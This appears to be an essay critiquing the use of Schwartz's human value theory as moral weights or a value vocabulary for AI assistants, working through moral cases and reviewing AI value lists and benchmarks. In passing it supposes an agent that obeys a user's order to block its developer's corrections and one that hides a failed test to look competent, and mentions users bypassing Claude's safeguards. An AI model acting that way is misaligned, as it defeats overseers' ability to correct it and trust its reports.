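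Even someone who would settle a moral conflict by adding up how strongly people want things could not use Schwartz's value priorities for the sum. The sum requires comparing how strongly different people want something. Centring scores on each person's own average removes this information, and differences in how people use rating scales distort the uncentred scores.

According to Schwartz, people usually attach more importance to values they can easily attain and less to values whose pursuit is blocked. For example, he says a woman in a society with common gender stereotypes is likely to be rewarded for benevolence and punished for seeking power. If she adapts, her profile will show high benevolence and low power. An assistant that weighed her options by this profile would direct her away from a leadership post, so the earlier punishment for seeking power would become a reason not to help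 her seek it.

People's priorities can hide what they need. Security and power, in the sense of material well-being, are exceptions, because people who suffer hardship and upheaval care more about these values. An assistant should not overrule a woman's priorities just because her society shaped them, since everyone's circumstances shape their priorities. Her priorities are evidence of what would make her life go well, but they can be mistaken.

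### Which values people regard as moral

A designer might repair the argument by counting only moral values. *Cultural Conceptions of Morality* (Vauclair, Wilson and Fischer, 2014) describes the social psychologist Klaus Helkama's proposal that people see universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition as moral values. In his account, universalism helps people settle conflicts and questions of justice, benevolence encourages them to be kind, and conformity and tradition help them resist temptation. As support, the paper cites a preliminary study of which values people typically view as moral, reported in *Universalism values and the inclusiveness of our moral universe* (Schwartz, 2007).

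These values do not include security or self-direction, although many moral disputes are about safety and freedom. Researchers also disagree about conformity. Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist, asked people whether breaking a rule would be acceptable in another country. He found that people widely judge violations of justice, rights and welfare to be wrong, but he treats conformity as social convention.

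Religious and non-religious people differ in which values they associate with morality. *Religiosity and the value of being moral* (2020) reports four studies with 918 participants, Jews in Israel and mainly Christians in the United States. Two studies examined how people's values relate to the importance they give to being moral, and two examined how people judge the morality of others. Throughout, morality was associated positively with benevolence and negatively with power. More religious participants connected morality more closely with conservation values, and less religious participants connected it more closely with universalism. A designer who wants to use only moral values would therefore have to choose which group's view of morality to follow.

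Even unanimous answers would show only what people believe is moral. If nearly everyone in a country thinks that wives must obey their husbands, a survey there will record obedience as a moral value.

### A patient who refuses treatment

A surgeon tells a 70-year-old woman that an infection in her leg will probably kill her unless he amputates. She understands this, thinks it over and refuses. In many countries the law allows adults who can understand and weigh their options to refuse even life-saving treatment.

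The circle describes this conflict best of the four discussed here. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience conflict between openness to change and conservation. If her health counts as security, operating would serve security but go against self-direction, which is opposite security on the circle.

The difficulty begins when a program has to decide. Suppose it uses a weighted sum. Operating satisfies security at 0.9 and self-direction at 0.1, while respecting her refusal satisfies security at 0.2 and self-direction at 0.9. If the weights of the two values add up to 1 and w is the weight she gives security, then

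score for operating = 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w,

score for respecting the refusal = 0.2w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.7w.

Operating wins if w is above about 0.53, so a woman who gives security a weight of 0.55 would lose her leg against her will, while one who gives it 0.50 would keep hers. But a cautious person has as much right to refuse as an adventurous one. Her refusal decides the matter because the leg is hers, whatever weight she gives security.

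The sum also gives security no further role once respecting the refusal scores higher. But the patient's safety still matters to the surgeon after she has refused. He has to make sure that she understood him, relieve her pain and tell her that she can change her mind. A good surgeon gives great importance to both values, which Heidari and colleagues' sum rule would not allow.

### A kind lie

A man gives a muddled speech at his father's funeral, then asks an old friend whether it was all right. She can tell him the truth, which would hurt him and can no longer improve the speech, or she can say that it was lovely.

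When a friend has to choose between an honest answer and a comforting one, both answers express benevolence. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* lists the survey items for this value, which include being honest, helpful, loyal and forgiving. An agent with a single score for benevolence would count both the truth and the comfort towards it, but couldn't represent that the friend has to give up one for the other. Giving benevolence more weight wouldn't help the agent choose, because it would strengthen the case for both answers.

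The nineteen-value version separates caring from dependability. If being dependable includes telling the truth, the program can now represent the conflict. But the two values are neighbours on the circle, and the typical person rates them almost equally, so a profile is little help in choosing between them. It's also not obvious that being dependable means telling the truth here, since the man may be relying on his friend to get him through the afternoon.

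The right choice seems to depend morally on whether he really wants to know, could still act on the answer, and would feel betrayed if he found out later. If he were giving the same speech again next week, the case for honesty would be much stronger, though the friend's values would be the same.

### A favour to a friend

A clerk in a town's housing office could move an old friend from number forty to number five on the waiting list for a flat. Loyalty to him belongs to benevolence, and equal treatment of the other applicants belongs to universalism. These values are adjacent on the circle, but they conflict here because there are too few flats.

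Economists have measured this conflict without using Schwartz's values. They ask people to divide a hypothetical sum of money between a random person and a member of one of their own groups, such as a friend or a neighbour. People who divide it more equally count as more universalist. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) analyses surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries and finds that these preferences vary with age and religiosity and predict many left-wing political views. An earlier version, *Moral Universalism* (2022), attributes the variation almost entirely to differing moral views about how to treat different relationships.

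In this task, every dollar for the stranger is a dollar less for the friend, so the two can't both gain. The economists' results don't contradict Schwartz's circle, because people answering his questionnaires can rate friends and strangers as highly as they like. A clerk may care about both more than most people do and still have to choose between them when there is only one flat to give.

How people understand universalism also varies between societies. In each of 66 societies, Schwartz counted how many survey items about the welfare of outsiders formed their own region on the society's map, instead of mixing with moral values that usually concern the in-group. He took a larger number to mean that people apply moral values and rules of fairness more widely. Data from 21 countries suggest that where this number is high, people understand universalism, but not benevolence, as applying to all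 members of society. So two clerks in different countries could give universalism the same importance but disagree about whether it covers the immigrants on the waiting list.

The average person considers caring for their own group more important than equality and justice for all. A clerk with a typical value profile who distributes a town's flats would therefore move a friend up the waiting list if this helped him as much as it harmed equal treatment. Yet most people would call this corrupt. They wouldn't object if she let him sleep on her sofa, although that also favours a friend over strangers who need a bed. The sofa belongs to her, while the flats belong to the town, which has entrusted her with distributing them fairly. Nothing in her value profile corresponds to this difference.

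### A small risk to many and a large loss to one

A workshop gives off fumes. Over ten years, each person living nearby has a one in 10,000 chance of dying from them. The town can stop the fumes only by closing the workshop, which would ruin its owner. The fumes will kill about five people if 50,000 live nearby, but most likely nobody if 100 do, since the expected number of deaths is then 0.01.

Many people would close the workshop in the first case and hesitate in the second, but the values involved are the same. The residents' lives and the owner's livelihood can both count as security. A program that adds up expected losses would then close the workshop if

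importance of security × number of residents × probability of death × badness of a death > importance of security × badness of the owner's ruin.

The importance of security appears on both sides and cancels out, so the decision depends entirely on the number of people, the probability and the size of the losses. A value profile contains none of these. If the owner's loss counts against achievement instead of security, the importance ratings no longer cancel out, but the program still needs those three numbers.

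Agent models can include the stakes, for instance in Heidari and colleagues' action weights, but the stakes are then part of the modeller's estimates of the effects, not the agent's priorities. Steinert describes values as tendencies whose importance varies within a range, so security could matter more in one situation than in another. But he ties this variation to whether the value is relevant, and security is relevant to both the 50,000 and the 100.

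Schwartz's questionnaires do mention risk. In a version published by GESIS, a German institute for social research, a portrait for the value of stimulation describes someone who "looks for adventures and likes to take risks". This measures whether people enjoy taking risks themselves. A mountaineer may score high on it and still think it wrong to expose her neighbours to fumes.

Adding up harms across people is itself a moral choice. Some philosophers reject it in certain cases, arguing that no number of mild headaches could outweigh one person's death. People on both sides can care equally about everybody's security, so knowing their value priorities wouldn't settle the debate.

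### Whose values an assistant serves

In each of these cases an agent also has to know whose priorities to use. Suppose a sales manager who rates power and achievement very highly asks her AI assistant to help her become head of her department. She first asks for help preparing for the interview, then for a message that falsely hints that her main rival has a drinking problem.

If the assistant follows her priorities, the slanderous message and the interview preparation both score high. One of the portraits for power in the GESIS version describes a person who "wants people to do what he/she says", and a head of department can expect that. Using the average human ranking instead would give power very little weight. This would lower the message's score, but also that of the interview preparation, which harms nobody. The assistant could include the rival's priorities too, but it doesn't know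 them, and the rival should be safe from slander whatever her values are.

The two requests express the same value but affect the rival differently. A lawyer can help a client get rich without caring about money herself, and still refuse to forge a signature for him. Similarly, an assistant can treat a user's wish for power as the user's own business, as long as something else limits what the assistant will do to other people.

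Tzeng and Dignum ask whose values AI systems should align with but leave the question open. In one of their examples, a manager tells an employee who values honesty to withhold information from a client during negotiations. They describe this as a short-term compromise, after which people tend to return to their values. This description considers only the employee's values. For the client, it matters whether the information would have changed her decision, and she may have signed the contract before the employee returns to being honest.

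People also expect others to share some of their values. In *What kinds of value motives guide people in their moral attitudes?*, Vauclair, Fischer and colleagues (2015) distinguish personal values from prescriptive ones, which people feel their society expects them to hold. Someone may value wealth simply because it's pleasant to be rich. Respect for tradition can also be a matter of taste, but people who regard it as prescriptive expect everyone else to respect tradition too.

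Vauclair and colleagues collected personal and prescriptive ratings of Schwartz's values from 1,456 students in eight countries and compared them with the students' moral attitudes. Personal ratings of openness to change versus conservation predicted these attitudes both between individuals and between countries. Prescriptive ratings predicted them only when averaged by country. This suggests that prescriptive values belong to the group more than to the individual, though eight student samples are a small basis for comparing countries.

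The standard questionnaires measure only how important a value is to the person, so an assistant that learns a father values tradition highly can't tell whether he wants help keeping a religious fast himself or making his adult daughter keep it. The second request needs her agreement, however important tradition is to him.

### Rights and prohibitions

A right protects its holder even when other people would prefer otherwise. People's value priorities can help predict whether they support a right. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz reports that people who gave more priority to hedonism and universalism tended to agree, while those who gave more priority to conformity and tradition tended to disagree.

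But if a program used such priorities to decide whether gay people should have this freedom, the answer would depend on how many conformists the country had. A right is meant to keep certain decisions out of this kind of calculation.

A prohibition raises a similar problem for a weighted sum. Suppose a police chief could calm a frightened town by framing an innocent man. If a program subtracts 0.9 for the injustice and adds 0.001 for each resident who feels safer, framing him gets a positive score once more than 900 residents feel safer. Giving the injustice ten times the weight would only raise the threshold to 9,000. To prohibit the act whatever the size of the town, the designer needs a rule that removes it from the options before the program adds anything up, because no finite weight excludes it in every case.

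Conformity to rules does not serve this purpose, although it may seem to. It measures how much a person cares about obeying rules and formal obligations in general, not which rules are right. A police officer who gives it top priority will refuse to frame the man if his superiors forbid it, but may help to frame him if they order it.

Research on behaviour also suggests that avoiding wrongdoing depends on more than caring about others. Myyry, Helkama and colleagues (2021), in *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, asked 758 students in Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland and Portugal whether they had done various morally relevant things. Only the contrast between self-transcendence and self-enhancement predicted helpful behaviour. Transgressions were related both to that contrast and to the one between hedonism and conformity. The students reported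 their own behaviour, and 82% were women, so the result may not hold for people in general. If it does, an agent trained only to be benevolent could lack part of what keeps people from doing wrong.

Sorting moral ideas into Schwartz's values can hide whether people think of them as rights or duties. Vauclair, Wilson and Fischer analysed what 415 students in four countries associated with a moral person. Concerns for justice and welfare were common in every country. Students in New Zealand and Germany more often named attributes connected with rights, while students in the Philippines and Brazil more often named attributes connected with duties. But when the researchers matched the answers to Schwartz's ten values, the ranking of moral values was very similar in all four countries. They warn that categories designed by experts may mask cultural differences.

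### What defenders can reply

Defenders of the theory can point out that Schwartz never claimed to settle moral questions. In an interview with Sanderson (2017), *I’ve built a good mousetrap and people come to use it*, he calls pure science "much more my orientation" and says that others may use the theory as they like. This answers all four cases as objections to the theory, which describes motives and was not meant to tell the surgeon or the clerk what to do. The cases remain objections to a builder who uses value priorities as moral weights.

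In the same interview, Schwartz makes a moral demand that isn't a value priority. He doesn't object to attempts to change people's values, but thinks people should understand what is being done and be free to resist. He doesn't make this freedom depend on how much they value self-direction.

A second reply is that the nineteen refined values make finer distinctions than the ten. They help most with the kind lie, where they separate two motives that a single benevolence score would combine. They also separate the sales manager's wish for money from a wish to control people, which an assistant might want to treat differently. They change little in the clerk's case, because the ten values already separate benevolence from universalism. In the workshop case, a program could label the risk to the residents as societal security and the owner's loss as personal security. But societal security means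 a safe and stable society, and a few extra deaths over ten years may not affect that stability.

The best reply is that an assistant can use the theory to describe its user's priorities and follow other rules about what it may do. This handles more of the cases, but those rules have to come from outside the theory.

| Case | What the other rule has to settle | What the priorities can still do |
|---|---|---|
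| Refused treatment | When a refusal is competent and therefore final | Suggest which alternatives to offer the patient |
| Kind lie | Whether kindness can ever justify a falsehood | Suggest what to mention first and how bluntly |
| Favour to a friend | Which goods a person must distribute impartially | Guide how she spends her own time and money |
| Small risk to many | Whether and how to add up risks to different people | Show which losses matter most to those affected |
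| Wish for power | What the assistant may do to third parties | Show which permitted goals the user wants help with |

A rule protects the patient or the innocent man only if it excludes options before the agent ranks the rest by its priorities. AGIMUD instead adds a separate term for compliance with rules to the motivational score, so the agent can still choose an action that breaks a rule if the action is attractive enough.

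This arrangement works least well for the kind lie. If the rule forbids all falsehoods, the friend has to find something true and comforting to say, perhaps that the man's father would have been proud of him for speaking. If the rule allows some falsehoods, it has to specify which, and the assistant must again judge whether the man really wants to know the truth at that moment.

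## Values missing from the list, and lists made for AI

People want AI systems to be honest and fair, protect privacy, show what they have done, answer for mistakes and accept correction. A designer who uses Schwartz's theory as a value vocabulary has to find these qualities in his circle of values or add them.

### Looking for honesty, privacy and fairness

A table in *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reproduces 56 terms from Schwartz's 1992 survey with their explanations. It matches the terms with seven things people may want an AI system to respect.

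| Wanted from an AI system | Closest terms in the survey | Place in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Honest (genuine, sincere) | Inside benevolence |
| Fairness | Equality (equal opportunity for all); social justice (correcting injustice, care for the weak) | Inside universalism |
| Health | Healthy (not being sick physically or mentally) | Usually inside security, although its questions did not cluster there |
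| Privacy | Preserving my public image, which concerns reputation | No term of its own |
| Transparency | Honest | No term of its own |
| Accountability | Responsible (dependable, reliable) | No term of its own |
| Acceptance of correction | Obedient (dutiful, meeting obligations); humble (modest, self-effacing) | No term of its own |

The 57-term version of the survey may not have exactly the same gaps.

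The closest terms in Schwartz's list are poor substitutes for the missing values. An agent that answers every question truthfully but keeps no record of its actions is honest without being transparent. An agent can be dependable for years and still leave nobody accountable when it deletes a customer's files. Obedience comes close to accepting correction, but an obedient agent might also follow a user's order to block its developer's corrections.

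Participants in the ValueCompass survey named most of these gaps. The researchers asked 112 people in seven countries which values AI should uphold when it assists with healthcare, education, writing or public finance. In their open answers, 27 mentioned fairness or bias, 10 accuracy, 8 transparency, 7 privacy and security, and 2 accountability. Another common theme, with 28 mentions, was that AI should remain subordinate to humans.

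The items that researchers in 18 countries added to Schwartz's survey fitted into the ten values, but this doesn't rule out gaps in the list. A privacy item, for example, would count as part of self-direction if people who care about privacy also tend to care about self-direction. The ten values would then cover the motive behind privacy, but a designer who set an agent's self-direction score still wouldn't have told it to keep medical records confidential.

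This evidence also concerns only people, so it does not show which values a machine needs. Even for people, Liscio and colleagues concede that Schwartz's categories do not capture the full diversity of values across cultures. Schwartz derived his list from the requirements of human societies, whereas the case for accepting correction starts from developers' need to change a system's goals if they gave it the wrong ones.

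A defender of the theory could reply that some of the missing entries aren't basic values. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) classes disclosing sources as a norm, not a value. Transparency and accountability might also be norms for AI systems, which people support because they value security or universalism. Schwartz's claim that his list is complete would then stand, but the designer would still have to write the norms.

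### Hedonism, stimulation and face in a machine

The list also contains values that are hard to apply to an AI system's own conduct. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) write in *Values in the Wild*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, that a language model's hedonism score is unlikely to reveal anything meaningful about its properties or behaviour. Many ValueCompass participants called wealth, health, ambition, an exciting life and enjoying life irrelevant to AI, often explaining that "AI is robots".

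Hedonism could mean that the system seeks its own pleasure, which assumes it can feel pleasure, or that it helps its user enjoy life, as a good holiday planner does. Shen and colleagues mix these two readings in their questionnaire, which changes "my public image" to the human's public image but describes a sense of belonging as the feeling that others care about "me". Someone who agrees that an assistant should align with "pleasure" could mean the assistant's pleasure or the user's.

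Stimulation is easier to interpret as a pattern of behaviour. An agent that tries an untested method when a routine one would work acts like someone who values novelty, whether or not it enjoys anything. Huang and colleagues match stimulation to intellectual curiosity and playfulness, among other values.

Face could describe an agent that hides a failed test to appear competent. Measuring this tendency would be useful because it works against transparency. But a high score would be a defect to fix in an agent, whereas in a person it is one of many possible priorities.

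Some human values also do not distinguish one AI system from another. In *Agent-ValueBench*, eight models all scored 10.0 on planning, one of its values about long-term orientation.

### Five Schwartz values and six duties

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) rewrote Schwartz's list for *Deep Value Benchmark*. They kept the five values they classed as social and dropped the five personal ones, because they wanted to study how AI agents should behave towards others. They also added six duties from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several *prima facie* duties, each binding unless a weightier duty conflicts with it.

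| Origin | Value or duty | What an AI agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | Security | Be safe and secure |
| Schwartz | Conformity | Conform to current social expectations and norms |
| Schwartz | Tradition | Respect traditional culture and religion |
| Schwartz | Benevolence | Enhance the welfare of its users |
| Schwartz | Universalism | Consider everyone's welfare, not only its users' |
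| Ross | Fidelity | Be honest and truthful |
| Ross | Reparation | Correct past errors |
| Ross | Justice | Consider who receives the benefits and harms of its actions |
| Ross | Beneficence | Maximise the total good |
| Ross | Non-maleficence | Avoid harming others |
| Ross | Self-improvement | Improve itself |

The researchers left out a seventh duty, gratitude, because it was unclear what a grateful agent should do.

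The new definitions change what the values mean. Benevolence now concerns an agent's users instead of the people one is close to, and universalism no longer mentions nature. Security was partly about the stability of society and is now a property of the agent. All five were goals that people could rank as they liked, and are now things an agent should do.

The duties fill some of the gaps. Honesty and fairness have their own entries, and reparation covers part of accountability. But privacy and transparency are still missing, and correcting one's own errors doesn't include letting others correct them. Dropping self-direction also creates a new gap. The paper's opening example is a patient who prefers doctors who take time to explain the options. The paper attributes this preference to the value of patient autonomy, which none of the eleven entries covers.

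The benchmark tests whether a model will identify the value behind the choices it sees someone make. In one example, a user chooses between AI tools for legal work. The preferred tool always avoids harm and adapts to its users, while the other always corrects past errors and never adapts. After 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the researchers swap the superficial features, and the model must predict whether the user will choose a tool that avoids harm but never adapts or one that corrects errors and adapts.

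Nine models predicted the choice that matched the value 30% of the time on average. Individual models ranged from 23% to 40%, while guessing would give 50%. Showing them more examples made almost no difference. Telling them to go by the value raised the rate to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The rate was highest for tradition (51%) and universalism (42%), and lowest for fidelity and self-improvement.

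The user's earlier choices fit both explanations equally well, so a model that relies on the surface feature hasn't made a logical mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that matches the value. In a related check, people predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. The 30% result therefore shows that these models lean towards surface features, but it doesn't show that they can't recognise values.

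Models were more likely to generalise a value that they rated as distinctive, with the odds rising by about 25% for each point on a ten-point scale. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a list of values should avoid entries that overlap as much as benevolence, beneficence and universalism do here.

### Lists taken from what models write

Huang and colleagues built their list from the values that Anthropic's Claude models expressed in use. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer required substantial interpretation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the normative considerations that seemed to guide each answer. This produced 3,307 different values, which the researchers grouped into 266 clusters, then 26, and finally five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal.

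The list fits an assistant's work much better than Schwartz's. Practical values and epistemic values (those concerning knowledge and reasoning) make up more than half of all occurrences. The most common values are helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). The closest term to an epistemic value in Schwartz's survey is "intelligent (logical, thinking)", which the ValueCompass questionnaire lists beside ambition and success. An agent that checked its reasoning carefully might therefore score higher on achievement.

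The longer list also shows how a value changes with the task. It lists autonomy separately for patients, learners and teams. Claude emphasised healthy boundaries in relationship advice and historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events. A designer of a tutoring program could start with the values that appear in tutoring and ignore most of the rest. The list includes responsiveness to feedback, a rare value that comes close to accepting correction. The researchers say every Schwartz value seems to have an equivalent in their list.

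But they count any normative consideration that influences an answer as a value. This definition is much broader than Schwartz's, and it includes clarity, which many people would call a quality of good writing. Frequency is also a poor measure of importance. A ranking by frequency would put clarity above preventing harm, because harm prevention tends to appear when Claude resists a user, and Claude strongly resisted in only 3% of conversations.

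The list describes what the models did, so it also contains rare entries such as "dominance" and "amorality". These helped the researchers find conversations in which users may have bypassed Claude's safeguards. Someone still has to decide which entries an assistant should follow, and a value that Claude never expressed can't appear. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the extracted values they checked, but a Claude model extracted them from Claude's own conversations and may have been inclined to find helpfulness.

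Other researchers have since reused the list. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used 276 of its values to label how models justified moral judgments, but warned that the values come from one family of models. With so many similar labels available, the labelling model often chose different ones when run again. Its choices had a similarity of 0.64 between repeated runs and 0.53 with a human judge's.

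*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) turned the clusters into about 266 short definitions that researchers can insert into steering prompts. Its instructions forbid softening words such as "balanced" in a definition, because other values in the set are supposed to counterbalance it. This resembles Schwartz's idea of competing values, but the set has no equivalent of his circle to show which values compete. That leaves 35,245 pairs of values to check for conflict, compared with 45 for a list of ten.

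*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* draws a much shorter list of five broad values from models' own vocabulary. A program extracted value-laden statements from text that models had written, named the value behind each and removed near-duplicates. The researchers then measured these values in 33 models, with 21 prompts each, and looked for groups of values that rose and fell together. The five broad values were social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Rationality, which includes objectivity and reliance on evidence, has no close counterpart among Schwartz's ten. The prompts steered the models towards particular values, so some of the variation came from the researchers.

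The five values predicted which of two models was safer with 87% accuracy, compared with 81% for Schwartz's four higher-order values and 74% for his ten. These figures varied by 9 to 16 points, so the advantage is uncertain. On a common measure of how well a structure fits the data, the new list scored 0.68, the four higher-order values 0.56 and the ten values 0.23. Researchers usually expect at least 0.90, so none of them describes the models' text well. On another measure, Schwartz's values fitted slightly better. The comparison favoured the new list because the researchers had derived it from half of the same data.

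The researchers named the values using Kaleido, a model that Sorensen and colleagues developed to generate the values, rights and duties that bear on a situation. Three annotators unanimously approved 91% of its output. Listing rights and duties separately from values is useful because a patient's right to refuse an amputation then need not be represented as a weight on self-direction.

### What a new list gives up

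These lists differ greatly in size and in how far anyone can compare an AI system's results with people's.

| List | Size | Made from | Human data for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | 10 or 19 values | Requirements of human life, checked in surveys | Decades of surveys in many countries |
| Shen and colleagues | 56 values | Schwartz's survey, with AI scenarios added | 112 people |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | 11 values and duties | Schwartz and Ross, reworded for AI agents | Checks of the test material, but no value profiles |
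| Huang and colleagues | 3,307 values in 266 clusters | 308,210 conversations with Claude | Values that users stated in the same conversations |
| *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach* | 5 broad values | Text written by language models | No human profiles on the five values |

Even where human data exist, they may not be comparable with data on an AI. Huang and colleagues inferred Claude's values from its choices but, to protect privacy, counted users' values only when users stated them. Professionalism appears for Claude in 22.9% of conversations and for users in 1.5%, but this doesn't mean Claude cares fifteen times as much about it. Rewording a Schwartz value for an agent causes a similar problem. The high average for benevolence across 49 groups describes how people feel about those close to them, so it can't serve as a benchmark for how an agent treats its users.

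Lists derived from models may also quickly become outdated. The study of Claude covers one week and one company's products, and it found noticeable differences even between models in the same family.

Schwartz's human survey data are a great advantage when a list is used for a simulated villager or a profile of a user, because both are meant to resemble a person. Losing the data matters less for an assistant's own conduct. The average human ranking is not a suitable target there, and entries for privacy and accepting correction are more useful than a comparison with how the public ranks hedonism. A new list still needs reasons for its entries, as Schwartz gave for his. In a review of 281 papers on aligning language technology with social expectations, Dönmez and Falenska found that researchers rarely justified their design choices with a theory.

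Researchers could also collect some of the missing data by asking people how much each value on an AI list matters in an assistant. The ValueCompass survey did something similar with Schwartz's terms, but it had only four respondents per country in each scenario.
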